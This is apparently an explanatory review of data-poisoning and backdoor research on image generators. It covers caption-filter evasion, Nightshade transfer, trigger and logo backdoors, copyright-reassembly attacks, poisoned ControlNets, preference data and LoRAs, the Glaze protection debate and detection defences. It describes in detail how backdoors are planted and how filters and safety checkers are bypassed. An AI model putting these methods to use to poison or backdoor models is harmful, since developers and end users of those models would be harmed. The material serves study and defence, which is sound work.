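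| Change before captioning | Mislabelled, basic attack | Mislabelled, adaptive attack | Wrong drawings, basic attack | Wrong drawings, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0% | 89% | 4% | 94% |
| Blur | 11% | 42% | 9% | 76% |
| Random noise | 26% | 63% | 58% | 86% |

JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely, but the adaptive attack recovered nearly all its strength. It also did fairly well against blur and noise, which it hadn't been designed to survive.

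Checking the new captions with CLIP had the same weakness. A filter that wrongly rejected 5% of clean pairs removed every sample from the basic attack but only 6% from the adaptive one. The filter also has to run after the captioner, because a check on the original web captions, like those described in the Qwen-Image and Z-Image reports, would compare the statue with its honest caption.

DiffPure, which needs more computation, adds noise to a picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it, along with any perturbation. It cut the adaptive attack's mislabelling rate to 1.7%, but it also removed detail that the captioner needed. The average CLIP score between original pictures and their captions fell from 0.31 to 0.24, and more than a quarter of the training set fell below 0.2, the cutoff under which developers typically discard pairs. A generator fine-tuned on clean pictures with these captions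 drew no birds when the researchers asked for two birds on rocks by the sea.

DiffPure took more than 26 days to process 50,000 pictures on one graphics processor. At that speed, the 100 million pictures in GPIC would take over 140 years. Captioning them would take about two months on a single H100, although the H100 is much faster than the processor used for DiffPure.

### Using several captioners

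A developer could also have several captioners describe each picture and choose among the captions. Nvidia did this for its generator SANA. *MONET* (2026), an open training collection, includes captions from four models.

How the developer chooses among captions matters a great deal. In one AMP experiment, the developer used three captioners and kept the caption with the highest CLIP score. The adaptive attack produced a false caption 99% of the time, because it had raised the CLIP scores of the false captions. When the choice was more random, the false-caption rate fell to 38%, but 60% of drawings were still wrong. Comparing the captions and discarding pictures on which they disagree might work better, at least until attackers learned to fool all the captioners together.

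### Does Nightshade carry over to newer generators?

Replacing the captions doesn't by itself stop Nightshade, whose altered dog pictures still look like dogs. Its inventors found that captions from BLIP barely weakened it. Today's longer captions might weaken it more because they also describe the background, whereas Nightshade's original captions focus on the poisoned word. For example, the captions in *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) average about 200 tokens (words or parts of words).

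It is less certain whether Nightshade works on a generator the attacker doesn't have. The AMP paper says clean-label attacks of this kind need access to the generator, whereas a false caption should harm any generator. But Shan and colleagues, who share members with the AMP group, had already measured success rates of 72% to 90% in their transfer test.

The choice of generators may explain part of the disagreement. Nightshade has to change the output of the generator's image encoder, and the four models in the transfer test date from 2023 or earlier. If their encoders had learned similar features, a perturbation made for one could work on the others. For this to be the whole explanation, the similarity would have to extend to DeepFloyd, which has a different architecture from the other three but was also vulnerable to poisoned samples made using them.

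Newer generators use different encoders. Z-Image uses FLUX's encoder, and Qwen-Image uses one designed for both pictures and video. HunyuanImage 3.0 has its own, which shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 16, while earlier designs typically used 8. Nightshade's published transfer test covers none of these.

The test was also lenient because it counted any wrong concept as a success. A perturbation that transferred only partly could still score well if it made the generator draw the wrong concept. Testing old Nightshade samples on a generator with a new encoder, and counting only images of the substitute concept, would help settle the question.

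## Can poisoned data plant triggers, logos or copied pictures in an image generator?

People who use Nightshade want the damage to show. Other attackers want a generator that works normally for almost everyone but draws an image they chose when given a particular prompt, or adds a company's logo to otherwise good pictures. Several well-known backdoors of this kind need more than poisoned data. The attacker in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) alters the text encoder, and early attacks such as BadDiffusion and TrojDiff change both the training loss and the way the finished model removes noise. Most of the attacks below change only the data, and the exceptions are marked.

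### A classifier's trigger in a generator's training set

*From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls* tested BadNets, a poisoning method for classifiers, on an image generator without changing the training procedure. The researchers used ImageNette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. They stamped a small black-and-white square on 10% of the pictures from nine of the classes and changed their captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". They left the pictures of real garbage trucks unaltered. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on this dataset and had it generate 1,000 images of garbage trucks.

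An attacker can add the trigger to a picture given to a classifier, but a text-to-image model receives only text, so the square could appear only in its output. It appeared in 73.4% of the generated images. In 54% of all images, it appeared with the wrong subject, as expected from the false captions. In the other 19.4%, it appeared with a garbage truck, a combination that never occurred in the training set.

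The researchers call this trigger amplification. The fair comparison is not with the 10% poisoning rate but with the square's share of the pictures captioned "garbage truck". If $p$ is the share of other pictures that the attacker alters, $N_{nt}$ the number of those other pictures and $N_t$ the number of real garbage trucks, that share is

$$p_t=\frac{p\,N_{nt}}{p\,N_{nt}+N_t}\approx\frac{0.1\times 9}{0.1\times 9+1}\approx 47\%$$

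for ten classes of equal size. The same calculation gives the third column of this table, which also covers Caltech15, a set of 15 classes with 200 pictures each:

| Training set | Other pictures altered | Square's share under the attacked caption | Drawings with square, wrong subject | Drawings with square, right subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 33.8% | 16.4% |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 54.0% | 19.4% |
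| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 52.8% | 37.6% |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 69.6% | 24.4% |

Wrong subjects were only 3 to 12 percentage points more common than in the training data. Most of the amplification came from squares on pictures of the right subject. A likely cause is guidance, a standard technique that exaggerates the difference between the model's noise estimate with the prompt and its estimate without it. Squares and garbage trucks appeared only under the garbage truck caption, whereas churches and golf balls also had captions of their own, so guidance should favour garbage trucks with squares. Stronger guidance did produce more squares, but the researchers didn't test this explanation directly.

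At a poisoning rate of 1%, most of the generated pictures with the square showed the right subject, so the team tried using the generator's pictures to train a classifier. A ResNet-50 trained directly on the 1% poisoned ImageNette gave the attacker's answer for 87% of pictures with the square. Training it on the generated pictures instead cut that to 0.65%, because their labels were mostly right, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.4% to 96.9%. The method was also unreliable. At a 5% poisoning rate the attack still succeeded 56% of the time, and on Caltech15 an attack with a fainter trigger succeeded 48% of the time even at 1%.

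The team also tried a clean-label backdoor designed for classifiers, which keeps the captions true and adds a perturbation that makes the object harder to learn. The generator copied the trigger into its images but never drew the wrong subject. The perturbation raises a classifier's loss but has little effect on a diffusion model, so an attacker who wants true captions to produce images of the wrong subject needs something like Nightshade, which targets the generator's own image encoder.

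### Ordinary prompts as triggers

An attacker who wants to control when a generator misbehaves has to put the trigger in the text. The trigger can be an ordinary phrase. Wu and colleagues used 20 copies and variants of a hateful meme to make Stable Diffusion 2 draw it for "a photo of a cat". They imagine an attacker choosing a phrase that members of the targeted group are likely to type. Safety filters may not help. Stable Diffusion's built-in checker accepts Pepe the Frog, one of the memes they used, and a detector with over 90% accuracy on five kinds of unsafe picture was only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

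Their attacker does the fine-tuning, then publishes the poisoned model or delivers it to a customer who paid for the training. This takes more control than posting pictures on the web, but the attacker needs very few pictures and doesn't have to outweigh other people's clean data.

The attack was easier to detect because its effect spread to prompts for similar things, so a customer could notice a problem without guessing the attacked phrase. Wu and colleagues had the models generate pictures for 2,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and compared them with the real photographs using FID, the measure of overall difference that Shan and colleagues also used. The score rose significantly after poisoning, so anyone who ran this routine test before and after fine-tuning would have a warning. The same kind of spread helps a Nightshade user, who wants "puppy" to fail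 along with "dog".

Adding correctly captioned pictures of a similar concept limits the spread. For one of the four memes, it cut the rise in FID by 82%. Wu and colleagues, who presented the work at USENIX Security in August 2025, also describe a variant that needs fewer poison samples, but the attacker must then accept whichever prompt works best.

### Reassembling a protected picture

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) showed in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* that a generator can sometimes reproduce a picture that was never in its training set, so removing protected pictures from the set may not prevent copying. They call their attack SilentBadDiffusion, and imagine the attacker as a copyright owner who wants evidence for a lawsuit against the developer.

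Suppose the protected picture shows a fox in a striped scarf beside a crooked lighthouse. A vision-language model describes each main element in a phrase, and a segmentation model cuts each one out. For every element, a language model writes new captions that include its phrase, and an image generator creates a new scene around the cut-out. One poison image might show the scarf on a snowman, and another the lighthouse behind a market. The attacker discards any image that looks too much like the original. After training, a prompt that combines all the phrases leads the model to put the elements back together in one picture.

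The poison images have accurate captions, and none is a copy of the protected picture. Wang and colleagues measured resemblance with SSCD, a model that detects copied images, and counted a generated image as a success if its similarity to the protected picture scored above 0.5. The closest poison image for each target scored about 0.44 on average, lower than the closest ordinary picture in one of their clean datasets. The 0.5 threshold comes from earlier research on copying by diffusion models, and a court might judge copying differently.

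The researchers tried to plant 20 pictures in each of two settings, one at a time. For each target picture, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and generated 100 images. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 33% of the generated images copied the target when the clean set was 842 Pokémon pictures, and 48% did when it was 3,000 pictures from LAION. With the LAION set, the attacker needed about 300 poison images to plant one picture.

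They then kept the poison at an average of 118 images per target and enlarged the clean set:

| Poisoning rate | Clean pictures | Drawings that copied the target |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 5,000 | 25.2% |
| 1.2% | 10,000 | 15.7% |
| 0.4% | 30,000 | 4.6% |
| 0.2% | 60,000 | 1.1% |

The paper's abstract highlights the 0.20% poisoning rate, at which about one drawing in 90 was a copy. That may be enough for someone who can keep generating pictures and needs only one copy to show in court. But success drops steeply as the poisoning rate falls, and it seems to depend more on that rate than on the number of poison images. In a separate test, 36 poison images among 10,000 clean ones succeeded 3.7% of the time, not much less than 118 among 30,000. With six poison images, no drawing was a copy. A larger clean set includes more ordinary foxes and lighthouses, which may be why it weakens the attack. These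 results don't suggest that 118 images would have any effect in a training set of hundreds of millions.

The title's claim that stronger models are easier to attack rests on five versions of Stable Diffusion. With 10% poison, the attack's success rate on the LAION set rose from 18% for version 1.1 to 48% for version 1.4, and from 9% to 33% on the Pokémon set. Wang and colleagues argue that the attack needs a model that can follow a long prompt and combine everything it names in one picture, which better models do more reliably. Version 1.5 was slightly less vulnerable than 1.4, and they cite an evaluation that rated it slightly worse at following prompts. The explanation is plausible, but all five versions share one design and differ mainly in how long they were trained. The main experiments didn't include larger or newer generators.

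Getting the images into a training set is also harder than Wang and colleagues suggest. They propose buying lapsed domains, hosting the poisoned images there and changing the captions, but buying a domain gives the attacker no control over the captions. The attacker would have to post pictures and captions before someone compiles the training set, or contribute to a fine-tuning set. A developer who rewrote the captions could also remove the phrases that link the pieces, unless the new captions happened to use similar words each time.

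### Logos that need no trigger

An advertiser would want a logo to appear whatever the user types. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) built on a known fault of fine-tuning, which is that a model learns anything that recurs in its training pictures. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. When they then asked the model for a cosy campfire, the picture also included the toy.

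To do this unobtrusively with a logo, they first taught an image generator to draw the logo. They then had it make small, repeated edits to each training picture until the logo appeared somewhere, such as on a bag or a cup, and took that as a natural place for it. Finally, they painted the logo into the original picture at that spot, matching the picture's style, and sharpened the details. Although the logo is visible, GPT-4o rejected the altered pictures only slightly more often than the originals when asked to pick out unsuitable ones.

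The next table shows how often the logo appeared in pictures from Stable Diffusion XL after fine-tuning on high-quality Midjourney images. The results without a trigger are averages over eight invented logos, with 100 varied prompts. In the other two columns, the altered pictures either had "4K, high quality" added to their captions or all showed backpacks. The prompts for each column used the matching words.

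| Share of the fine-tuning set altered | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | – | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | – | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | – | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | – | – |
| 100% | 45.0% | – | – |

Without a trigger, the logo appeared about half as often in the generated images as in the training pictures, or slightly less. The black-and-white square in the garbage-truck experiment appeared more often in the generated images than in the training pictures. One possible reason for the difference is that guidance exaggerates features specific to a caption, while the logo was spread evenly over all captions. A small logo is also harder to draw well enough for the detector to recognise.

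When the logo was tied to a phrase, altering 5% of the set worked about as well as altering all of it without a trigger, probably because nearly every picture paired with the phrase had the logo. People often add "4K, high quality" to their prompts out of habit, so many would trigger the logo without knowing.

Jang and colleagues assume that the attacker uploads a complete fine-tuning set to a site such as Hugging Face. Such an attacker can supply 25% of a training set, which a stranger posting pictures on the web can't. The attacker doesn't need a copy of the victim's model, because the logo is an ordinary visible object and not a perturbation computed for one encoder. When every picture in the set was altered, the logo also appeared in 28% of drawings from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 24% from FLUX, a newer generator. Models fine-tuned on the poisoned model's drawings learned to draw the logo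 too.

The attack without a trigger relies on captions that leave the logo out, which may be a weakness. If a captioner wrote "a backpack with a round yellow logo", the model would probably learn to draw the logo mainly when a user asks for it.

### Poisoned add-ons

A ControlNet is an add-on network that lets people guide a generator with a picture as well as a prompt, such as an outline of the pose they want. The original generator stays fixed, and the add-on adjusts the generator's internal calculations at each step of noise removal. An attacker can hide a trigger in the guiding picture, much as with a classifier.

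In *Losing Control*, Lapid and Dubin (2025) placed their company's logo in the corner of some training pictures and extracted the outlines, so the logo's edges became part of the outline image. They paired each of these outlines with a pornographic or otherwise unsafe picture instead of the original. They trained ControlNets for two versions of Stable Diffusion on 1,000 pictures from either ImageNet or CelebA-HQ, a set of celebrity portraits. They counted a generated picture as a success if a detector classified it as unsafe and CLIP scored it as similar to the attacker's picture.

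| Training pictures | Generator | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet | Stable Diffusion 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| CelebA-HQ | Stable Diffusion 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

So ten poisoned pairs were often enough. But the success rate was sometimes lower with more poison, by as much as 24 percentage points, so training runs seem to vary a great deal and no single result is very reliable. In tests with 5% poison, the backdoor had almost no effect when the user set the ControlNet's weight, which controls how strongly the add-on influences the image, below 0.4 on a scale up to 1.

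Lapid and Dubin describe two attackers. One contributes pairs to a training set but has no part in the training. The other uploads a finished ControlNet to a site where people download it without checking it. The experiments fit the first attacker, who must control at least ten or so pairs in a small set, including the outlines. The second attack is probably more practical, since most users download a ControlNet instead of training their own, but that attacker controls all the data and the training. In both cases, someone still has to submit an outline that contains the logo.

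### Poisoned preferences

Many recent generators also learn from people's choices between pairs of pictures. Duan and colleagues, who showed that clean training of this kind can weaken earlier poison, designed an attack called BadReward on the choices themselves. In one common method, the developer trains a reward model, which gives a score $r$ to a picture $x$ for a prompt $p$, by minimising

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(p,x^{+})-r(p,x^{-})\big)\big]$$

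where $x^{+}$ is the picture people preferred, $x^{-}$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The generator then draws pictures and adjusts its parameters to earn higher scores. In the other main method, direct preference optimisation, the developer trains the generator on the pairs without a separate reward model.

Suppose an attacker wants strawberries in every picture of fruit. If they control the annotations, they can submit pairs in which the picture with strawberries is marked as preferred. More realistically, they submit pairs for honest annotators to judge. Each pair contains a poor picture of fruit and a good one without strawberries. The attacker uses feature collision again, changing each pixel value in the good picture by at most 8 out of 255 so that the reward model's image encoder represents it much like a picture with strawberries.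 Annotators choose the better picture, and the reward model learns to reward strawberries.

In a small blind test, annotators preferred the altered picture in 92% of 120 pairs and flagged fewer than 1% as suspicious. Duan and colleagues then poisoned 2% of a preference set and trained Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 on it with both methods, for six goals each. In 22 of the 24 cases, the unwanted content appeared in 41% to 97% of generated images, compared with at most 27% for the clean models.

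Both failures were attempts to make Stable Diffusion 3.5 draw cats in an anime style, with success rates of 2% and 16%. The clean model had drawn no anime-style cats in 256 attempts. A reward can only reinforce something the generator already draws occasionally, a limit that doesn't apply to ordinary poisoned pictures.

The attacker needs access to the annotation process and a copy of the reward model's image encoder, or of the generator's own encoder if the developer trains on the pairs directly. Many reward models use open encoders such as CLIP, so the copy may be easy to get. It is harder to judge how easily an attacker could get access to the annotation process, which Duan and colleagues assume. They also didn't test whether AI judges, which some developers use instead of people, would choose the altered pictures.

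### Poisoned plug-ins

Anyone can skip the problem of getting data into someone else's training set by distributing a finished plug-in. The usual kind is a LoRA, a small file that changes a generator's style or teaches it a character. If $W$ is one of the generator's tables of parameters, the plug-in replaces it with

$$W'=W+\alpha\,BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much smaller tables and the user sets the strength $\alpha$. People often combine several LoRAs by adding their changes together, then upload the mixture for others.

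Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *Customization under Fire*, studied attackers who upload poisoned LoRAs, a type of plug-in for image generators, to the sharing sites Civitai and Liblib. The attacker trains the LoRA on their own data and can't alter public datasets. In NIST's terms this is model poisoning, because the victim receives altered parameters and never sees the training pictures. One version makes everyday words produce promotional or political content. Another produces harmful pictures only when the prompt contains a secret phrase. To attract downloads, the attacker can offer a free imitation of a popular paid LoRA.

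Chen and colleagues report that the plug-ins passed both sites' checks and had success rates of about 100% on each. The backdoor also survived when they used the LoRA with other base models or merged it more than five times, because they had trained it to withstand such changes. The sites examine preview pictures and text but, according to Chen and colleagues, have no tools for finding malicious behaviour in the parameters. A user who downloads a merged LoRA may not know that it contains the poisoned one.

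## Can artists protect their pictures by altering them before posting?

People use LoRAs and other kinds of fine-tuning to copy a living artist's style. They download about 20 of the artist's pictures, fine-tune an open generator on them with the artist's name in the captions, and can then generate pictures of any subject in that style. Artists can try to prevent this by using a tool such as Glaze, Mist or Anti-DreamBooth to add a perturbation to their pictures before posting them, so that the fine-tuned generator learns the wrong style.

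Unlike Glaze, Nightshade is meant to deter developers from training on pictures without permission, not to protect the picture that carries it. An artist who posts a Nightshade picture of a dog hopes to make some future generator worse at drawing dogs. That takes many altered pictures, and they have to get past a company's automatic filters. Glaze can work for one artist acting alone, but it has to withstand someone who wants that artist's style in particular and may work hard to copy it.

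The team behind Nightshade released Glaze first, in March 2023. They surveyed about 1,200 people, nearly all of them artists, for *Glaze* (2023). Of the artists, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security. More than 95% posted their work online, and 53% of those expected to remove some of it or post less. The team recruited through artists' networks, so people who already worried about AI were probably more likely to answer.

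### How Glaze disguises a style

Glaze alters a picture so that a generator's image encoder represents it as if it were in another style. Changing only the style is hard because the encoder's numbers also describe objects, layout and colour, which the generator needs to rebuild the whole picture. Earlier tools, made to confuse face recognition, shifted all the features at once and did little to stop imitation, even when their changes were clearly visible.

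Glaze first picks a target style, such as cubism, at random from styles that are moderately far from the artist's own in feature space. An image generator then redraws the picture in that style, keeping its subject and layout. Finally, Glaze alters the original until the encoder's features for it resemble those of the redrawn picture. It minimises nearly the same formula as Nightshade, but uses the redrawn picture instead of a picture of another subject, with a visibility limit of normally 0.05. Because the two pictures show the same thing, their features differ mainly in style, so the limited perturbation mainly changes the style features.

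The perturbation can work even if it shifts the style only partway. A generator that learns a blend of two styles may draw realistic portraits with Van Gogh's thick brushstrokes, which are no use to someone who wanted the original realistic style.

Glaze's developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on protected and unprotected pictures and showed the results to professional artists, next to originals by the imitated artist. The artists rated the protection successful in 93–94% of cases with Glaze and 4–5% without it. Badly drawn imitations also counted as successes. The success rate stayed above 90% when the imitator used a different encoder from Glaze's. More than 92% of the artists said they would post pictures altered this much instead of the originals, and almost a third would accept clearly visible changes, with the limit on the size of the perturbation set four times as high.

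### How many pictures an artist has to alter

Unlearnable examples lose nearly all their effect on a classifier if a fifth of the training set stays clean. Most artists already have years of unaltered work online, so a similar weakness would make Glaze almost useless to them. In the Glaze team's tests, protection weakened as the share of unaltered pictures rose, but artists still rated it successful 87.2% of the time when only 25% of the pictures were altered. This is probably because the generator learns one style from the whole set, and the altered pictures pull it towards the target style.

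This result assumes that the imitator trains on every picture. The team used 24 training pictures for each historical artist, so if 25% of a set that size were altered, 18 pictures would be unaltered. An imitator who could detect the altered pictures could train on only those 18, which later experiments showed to be enough for a good imitation. Once a reliable detector exists, an artist therefore needs to alter most of the pictures that an imitator can find.

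Protected pictures may take years to become a large share of an artist's online work. Over 40% of the surveyed artists with work online expected to add more than a quarter of their current total in the next year. If they protected all the new pictures, a little over a fifth of their online work would then be protected.

### What the perturbations do to training

Anti-DreamBooth attacks another part of the generator. Its inventors wanted to stop people from making fake pictures of a particular person, but it can also disrupt the imitation of a style. It looks for the perturbation that makes the generator's estimate of the noise as wrong as possible:

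$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\rVert^2\right],\qquad z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,F(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\kappa$ is the most that any pixel value may change, $F$ is the image encoder and $z_t$ is the encoded picture mixed with noise. The rest is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model. The trainer lowers this loss by changing the parameters $\theta$, while the person protecting the picture raises it by changing the pixels. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes Mist as an attack on the encoder, like Glaze, while *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among methods that attack both parts.

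Styborski and colleagues studied how such perturbations affect textual inversion, a light form of fine-tuning. The trainer invents a new word and leaves the generator unchanged. Training adjusts only the list of numbers that represents the word, until the word fits a few pictures of, say, a toy elephant. To see which parts of a picture the word affected, the researchers replaced the word's numbers with random ones and recorded where the generator's noise estimate changed.

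After training on clean pictures, the word mainly affected the toy, but after training on altered pictures its effect spread far into the background. Training on clean pictures also lowered the loss mostly inside the toy, while training on altered ones lowered it by the same proportion inside and outside. The word had become tied to the perturbation as well as to the toy. This happens because the formula adds up errors over the whole picture but limits the change to each pixel separately, so a perturbation has the most effect when it uses every pixel.

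Styborski and colleagues measured the damage by scoring how closely the generated objects resembled the clean photographs. The score averaged 0.46 after training on clean pictures and 0.21 after training on altered ones, across six kinds of perturbation. It returned to 0.46 when they compressed the altered pictures, trained only at heavier noise levels, where the perturbations have little effect, and ignored errors outside the object. The last change wouldn't help someone copy a style, because a style fills the whole picture, but the score still reached 0.43 without it. The six methods didn't include Glaze, although one attacks the encoder in a similar way.

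### Simple ways round the protection

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth against a moderately determined imitator. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each at the tools' strongest settings, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. They also tried four ways of weakening the perturbations before fine-tuning, mostly with ready-made image-processing tools that were publicly available when the protections came out.

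For each of ten prompts, five people compared a picture from this generator with one from a generator fine-tuned on the artist's unprotected work. They chose the better-looking picture and, in a separate study, the one closer to the artist's style. People would prefer the imitation made from protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection did nothing, and almost never if it worked perfectly.

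With the best single method for weakening the perturbation, people preferred the imitation a median of more than 40% of the time against each of the three tools. The rates were similar for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). Against Glaze, people preferred the imitation 30% of the time even when the researchers did nothing to weaken the perturbation. Hönig and colleagues calculate that Glaze's original results imply at most 10%. They used a standard public fine-tuning program instead of the Glaze team's. They think small differences between the two programs explain the higher rate, and artists can't control which program an imitator uses.

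An imitator can also try all four methods and keep the best picture. Pictures chosen this way did at least as well as those made from unprotected art, though the comparison was between the best of four attempts and a single attempt.

The raters were paid online workers, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to join a study that might show the tools' limits. Artists might have noticed flaws that the workers missed. Hönig and colleagues reply that the opinions of ordinary people, who may be an artist's customers, matter too. Protection also varied widely among the ten artists, and tended to hold up best for those whose style the generator copied poorly even from unprotected pictures.

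### Why software can recognise protected pictures

Glaze is free, but its developers keep the code private to make attacks harder. An attacker can still run the program on any number of pictures and study the results. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used this approach to train LightShed, a model that estimates and removes the perturbation in a picture. They report that it recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures without wrongly flagging any clean ones, and that it removes the perturbations effectively and works on several kinds of protection, including Glaze.

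The detection rate would be a serious problem for Nightshade. The best filter that Nightshade's inventors tried caught only 47% of the altered pictures. If artists had posted 20,000 altered pictures of one subject, that filter would leave about 10,600 in the training set. At LightShed's reported rate, four would remain:

$$20{,}000\times(1-0.9998)=4$$

This assumes the web pictures were altered with a version of Nightshade that the detector has been trained to recognise. A new version might get past the detector until someone retrained it.

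Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, investigated why detectors work so well. They found that the perturbations from Glaze and Nightshade have low entropy, meaning they are more regular and predictable than random noise. The perturbations also follow the picture's structure, with much of their energy in the same directions as its main lines and textures. This helps hide them from people but gives software a pattern to learn. Applying one tool after the other makes the pattern easier to detect.

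Adding randomness to a perturbation might hide it, but the perturbation also has to shift the encoder's output in a particular direction, so a completely random change would probably have little effect on training.

### The Glaze team's replies

The team had already responded to an earlier removal method, IMPRESS, in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (Shan, Wu and colleagues, 2023). They tested its code and found that it had a limited effect for artists who weren't well-known historical figures already in the generator's training data. They also criticised how its inventors had measured success. Hönig and colleagues addressed both objections by using human raters and including contemporary artists, and their best method worked equally well for contemporary and historical artists. The team may be right about IMPRESS, but their objections don't apply to removal methods in general.

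When Hönig and colleagues shared their results before publication, the team behind Glaze confirmed that the best method significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. The Glaze team responded with version 2.1 and argued that the method destroys details of the artwork along with the perturbation, especially in faces and textured pictures. But the study's raters judged both quality and style, with similar results, so the lost detail can't have mattered much on average for those ten artists. The Glaze team later ran the attackers' own code and acknowledged that it produced better pictures than its own version of the method.

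Updates help, but it is uncertain for how long. Hönig and colleagues published their method in June 2024. By September, *GLEAN* (2024) had described a removal model trained on pictures protected with version 2.1 and reported promising results.

The two groups also disagree about whether an imperfect tool is worth using. Hönig and colleagues warn that it can mislead artists into posting work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze team compares it to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful even though attackers sometimes get past them, and says artists understand that they will have to update their protection. But unlike updating a spam filter before the next message arrives, updating Glaze does nothing for copies that other people have already downloaded.

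Whether a tool like Glaze helps depends on what the artist would do without it. Someone who has to post pictures to find work loses a few minutes and a little image quality, and may deter less determined imitators. An artist who was planning to take their work down, as many in the survey were, takes a real risk by leaving it up and relying on Glaze to protect it. None of these studies measured whether the tools changed how much artists posted.

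Defenders of the tools could also argue that detection does artists no harm, because a developer that recognises protected pictures can leave them out of the training set, as the artists wanted. For a company training a base model, the perturbation would then work as a machine-readable "do not use" notice. But a company that can remove the perturbation can train on the picture anyway. Even if it leaves the picture out, easy filtering takes away the pressure to ask other artists for permission. The argument doesn't work for style imitation, because an imitator who wants one artist's style has a strong reason to remove the perturbation and train on the pictures.

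### Protection that has to last

Artists, like the makers of unlearnable examples, have to choose their protection when they post a picture, but an imitator can choose a method years later and needs only one that works. The Glaze website calls the tool "not a permanent solution" for this reason.

Developers can also change the generator to resist these alterations. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an image encoder built to resist small perturbations, and tests it against Nightshade, Mist and Glaze. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that general-purpose models can defeat protective perturbations even though they weren't built to do so, and warns that the threat may grow as these models improve.

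A tool that works for only a few years may be enough for some artists. In a survey by the Glaze team, more than 81% of artists said their style had changed during their career, and half of these were less concerned about the theft of their older styles.

### Who uses the tools, and is it fair?

People had downloaded Glaze and Nightshade more than 8.8 million times in total by April 2025, according to the LightShed researchers' website, which cites *Forbes*. This figure doesn't show how many artists use the tools or how many altered pictures are online. One person may download several versions, and others use WebGlaze, a free, invitation-only service for artists without a suitable computer. In July 2026, almost a year after the LightShed paper appeared, the Glaze website still listed IMPRESS and the method of Hönig and colleagues as the only known attacks.

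Copyright gives artists little protection against imitation of their style. After OpenAI introduced an image mode in ChatGPT in March 2025, people used it to make pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. Legal analysts cited in the LightShed paper said the studio had few options because copyright protects specific works rather than styles. OpenAI later blocked some requests for the styles of living artists. Glaze probably wouldn't have helped the studio much either, since it is less effective or ineffective for styles the base model has already learned.

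Supporters see the tools as self-defence. Most of the artists surveyed objected to companies taking their work without permission or payment, and the Glaze team argues that laws may come too late to help artists. Artists who alter their own pictures don't break into anyone's computer, and the pictures can harm a model only if someone chooses to train on them. But when *MIT Technology Review* asked OpenAI about the tools, the company said it was working to make its systems more robust against "this type of abuse", as quoted by Wikipedia.

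Nightshade is harder to justify than Glaze, because Glaze makes a picture less useful to someone who copies it, while Nightshade is meant to damage someone else's product. The damage could also affect universities and small open projects that train on the same public pictures, as well as ordinary users of the models. A court might have to decide whether posting one's own altered picture counts as interfering with another person's computer system, and whether the artist's intention to cause damage matters. Artists who post a clear notice that they don't allow training would probably have a better defence than those who hide the poison and hope that someone trains on it.

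### Has a commercial generator suffered?

The Glaze team tested its protection against one commercial service, Scenario, which fine-tunes a generator on pictures a customer uploads. They uploaded work by 23 artists without knowing which model or method the service used. Raters called the protection successful about 92% of the time, compared with 6–7% for unprotected pictures. This was a realistic test of imitation, but it dates from 2023 and is little evidence of how well the protection works against a service that cleans pictures before training.

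None of this research shows that Nightshade has damaged a commercial base model. If the extrapolation from Shan and colleagues' experiments is right, corrupting such a model's response to an average word would take about 20,000 altered pictures. Artists who don't coordinate would probably spread theirs over many subjects and substitute concepts, which would weaken the effect on any one word. If a commercial generator did start drawing dogs badly, outsiders would struggle to prove that poisoning was the cause, and the company would have little reason to tell them.

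## How can poisoned training data be detected or made harmless?

Developers can remove suspicious samples before training, use a training method that limits the influence of any small group of samples, or test and repair the trained model. Most defences were designed for classifiers, and many look for backdoors, because the poisoned samples in a backdoor attack share a trigger.

### Spectral signatures

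Poison samples that are hard to find by their pixels can stand out once a network has learned from them. Suppose an attacker has added car photographs with a trigger to the class "cat". To classify them as cats, the network has to respond strongly to the trigger, so their features contain a signal that ordinary cats lack. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for that signal as follows:

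1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Take the pictures with one label, record their features from a late layer, and calculate the average.
3. Find the direction in feature space along which these pictures vary most.
4. Score each picture by how far it lies from the average along that direction, and discard those with the highest scores.
5. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining pictures.

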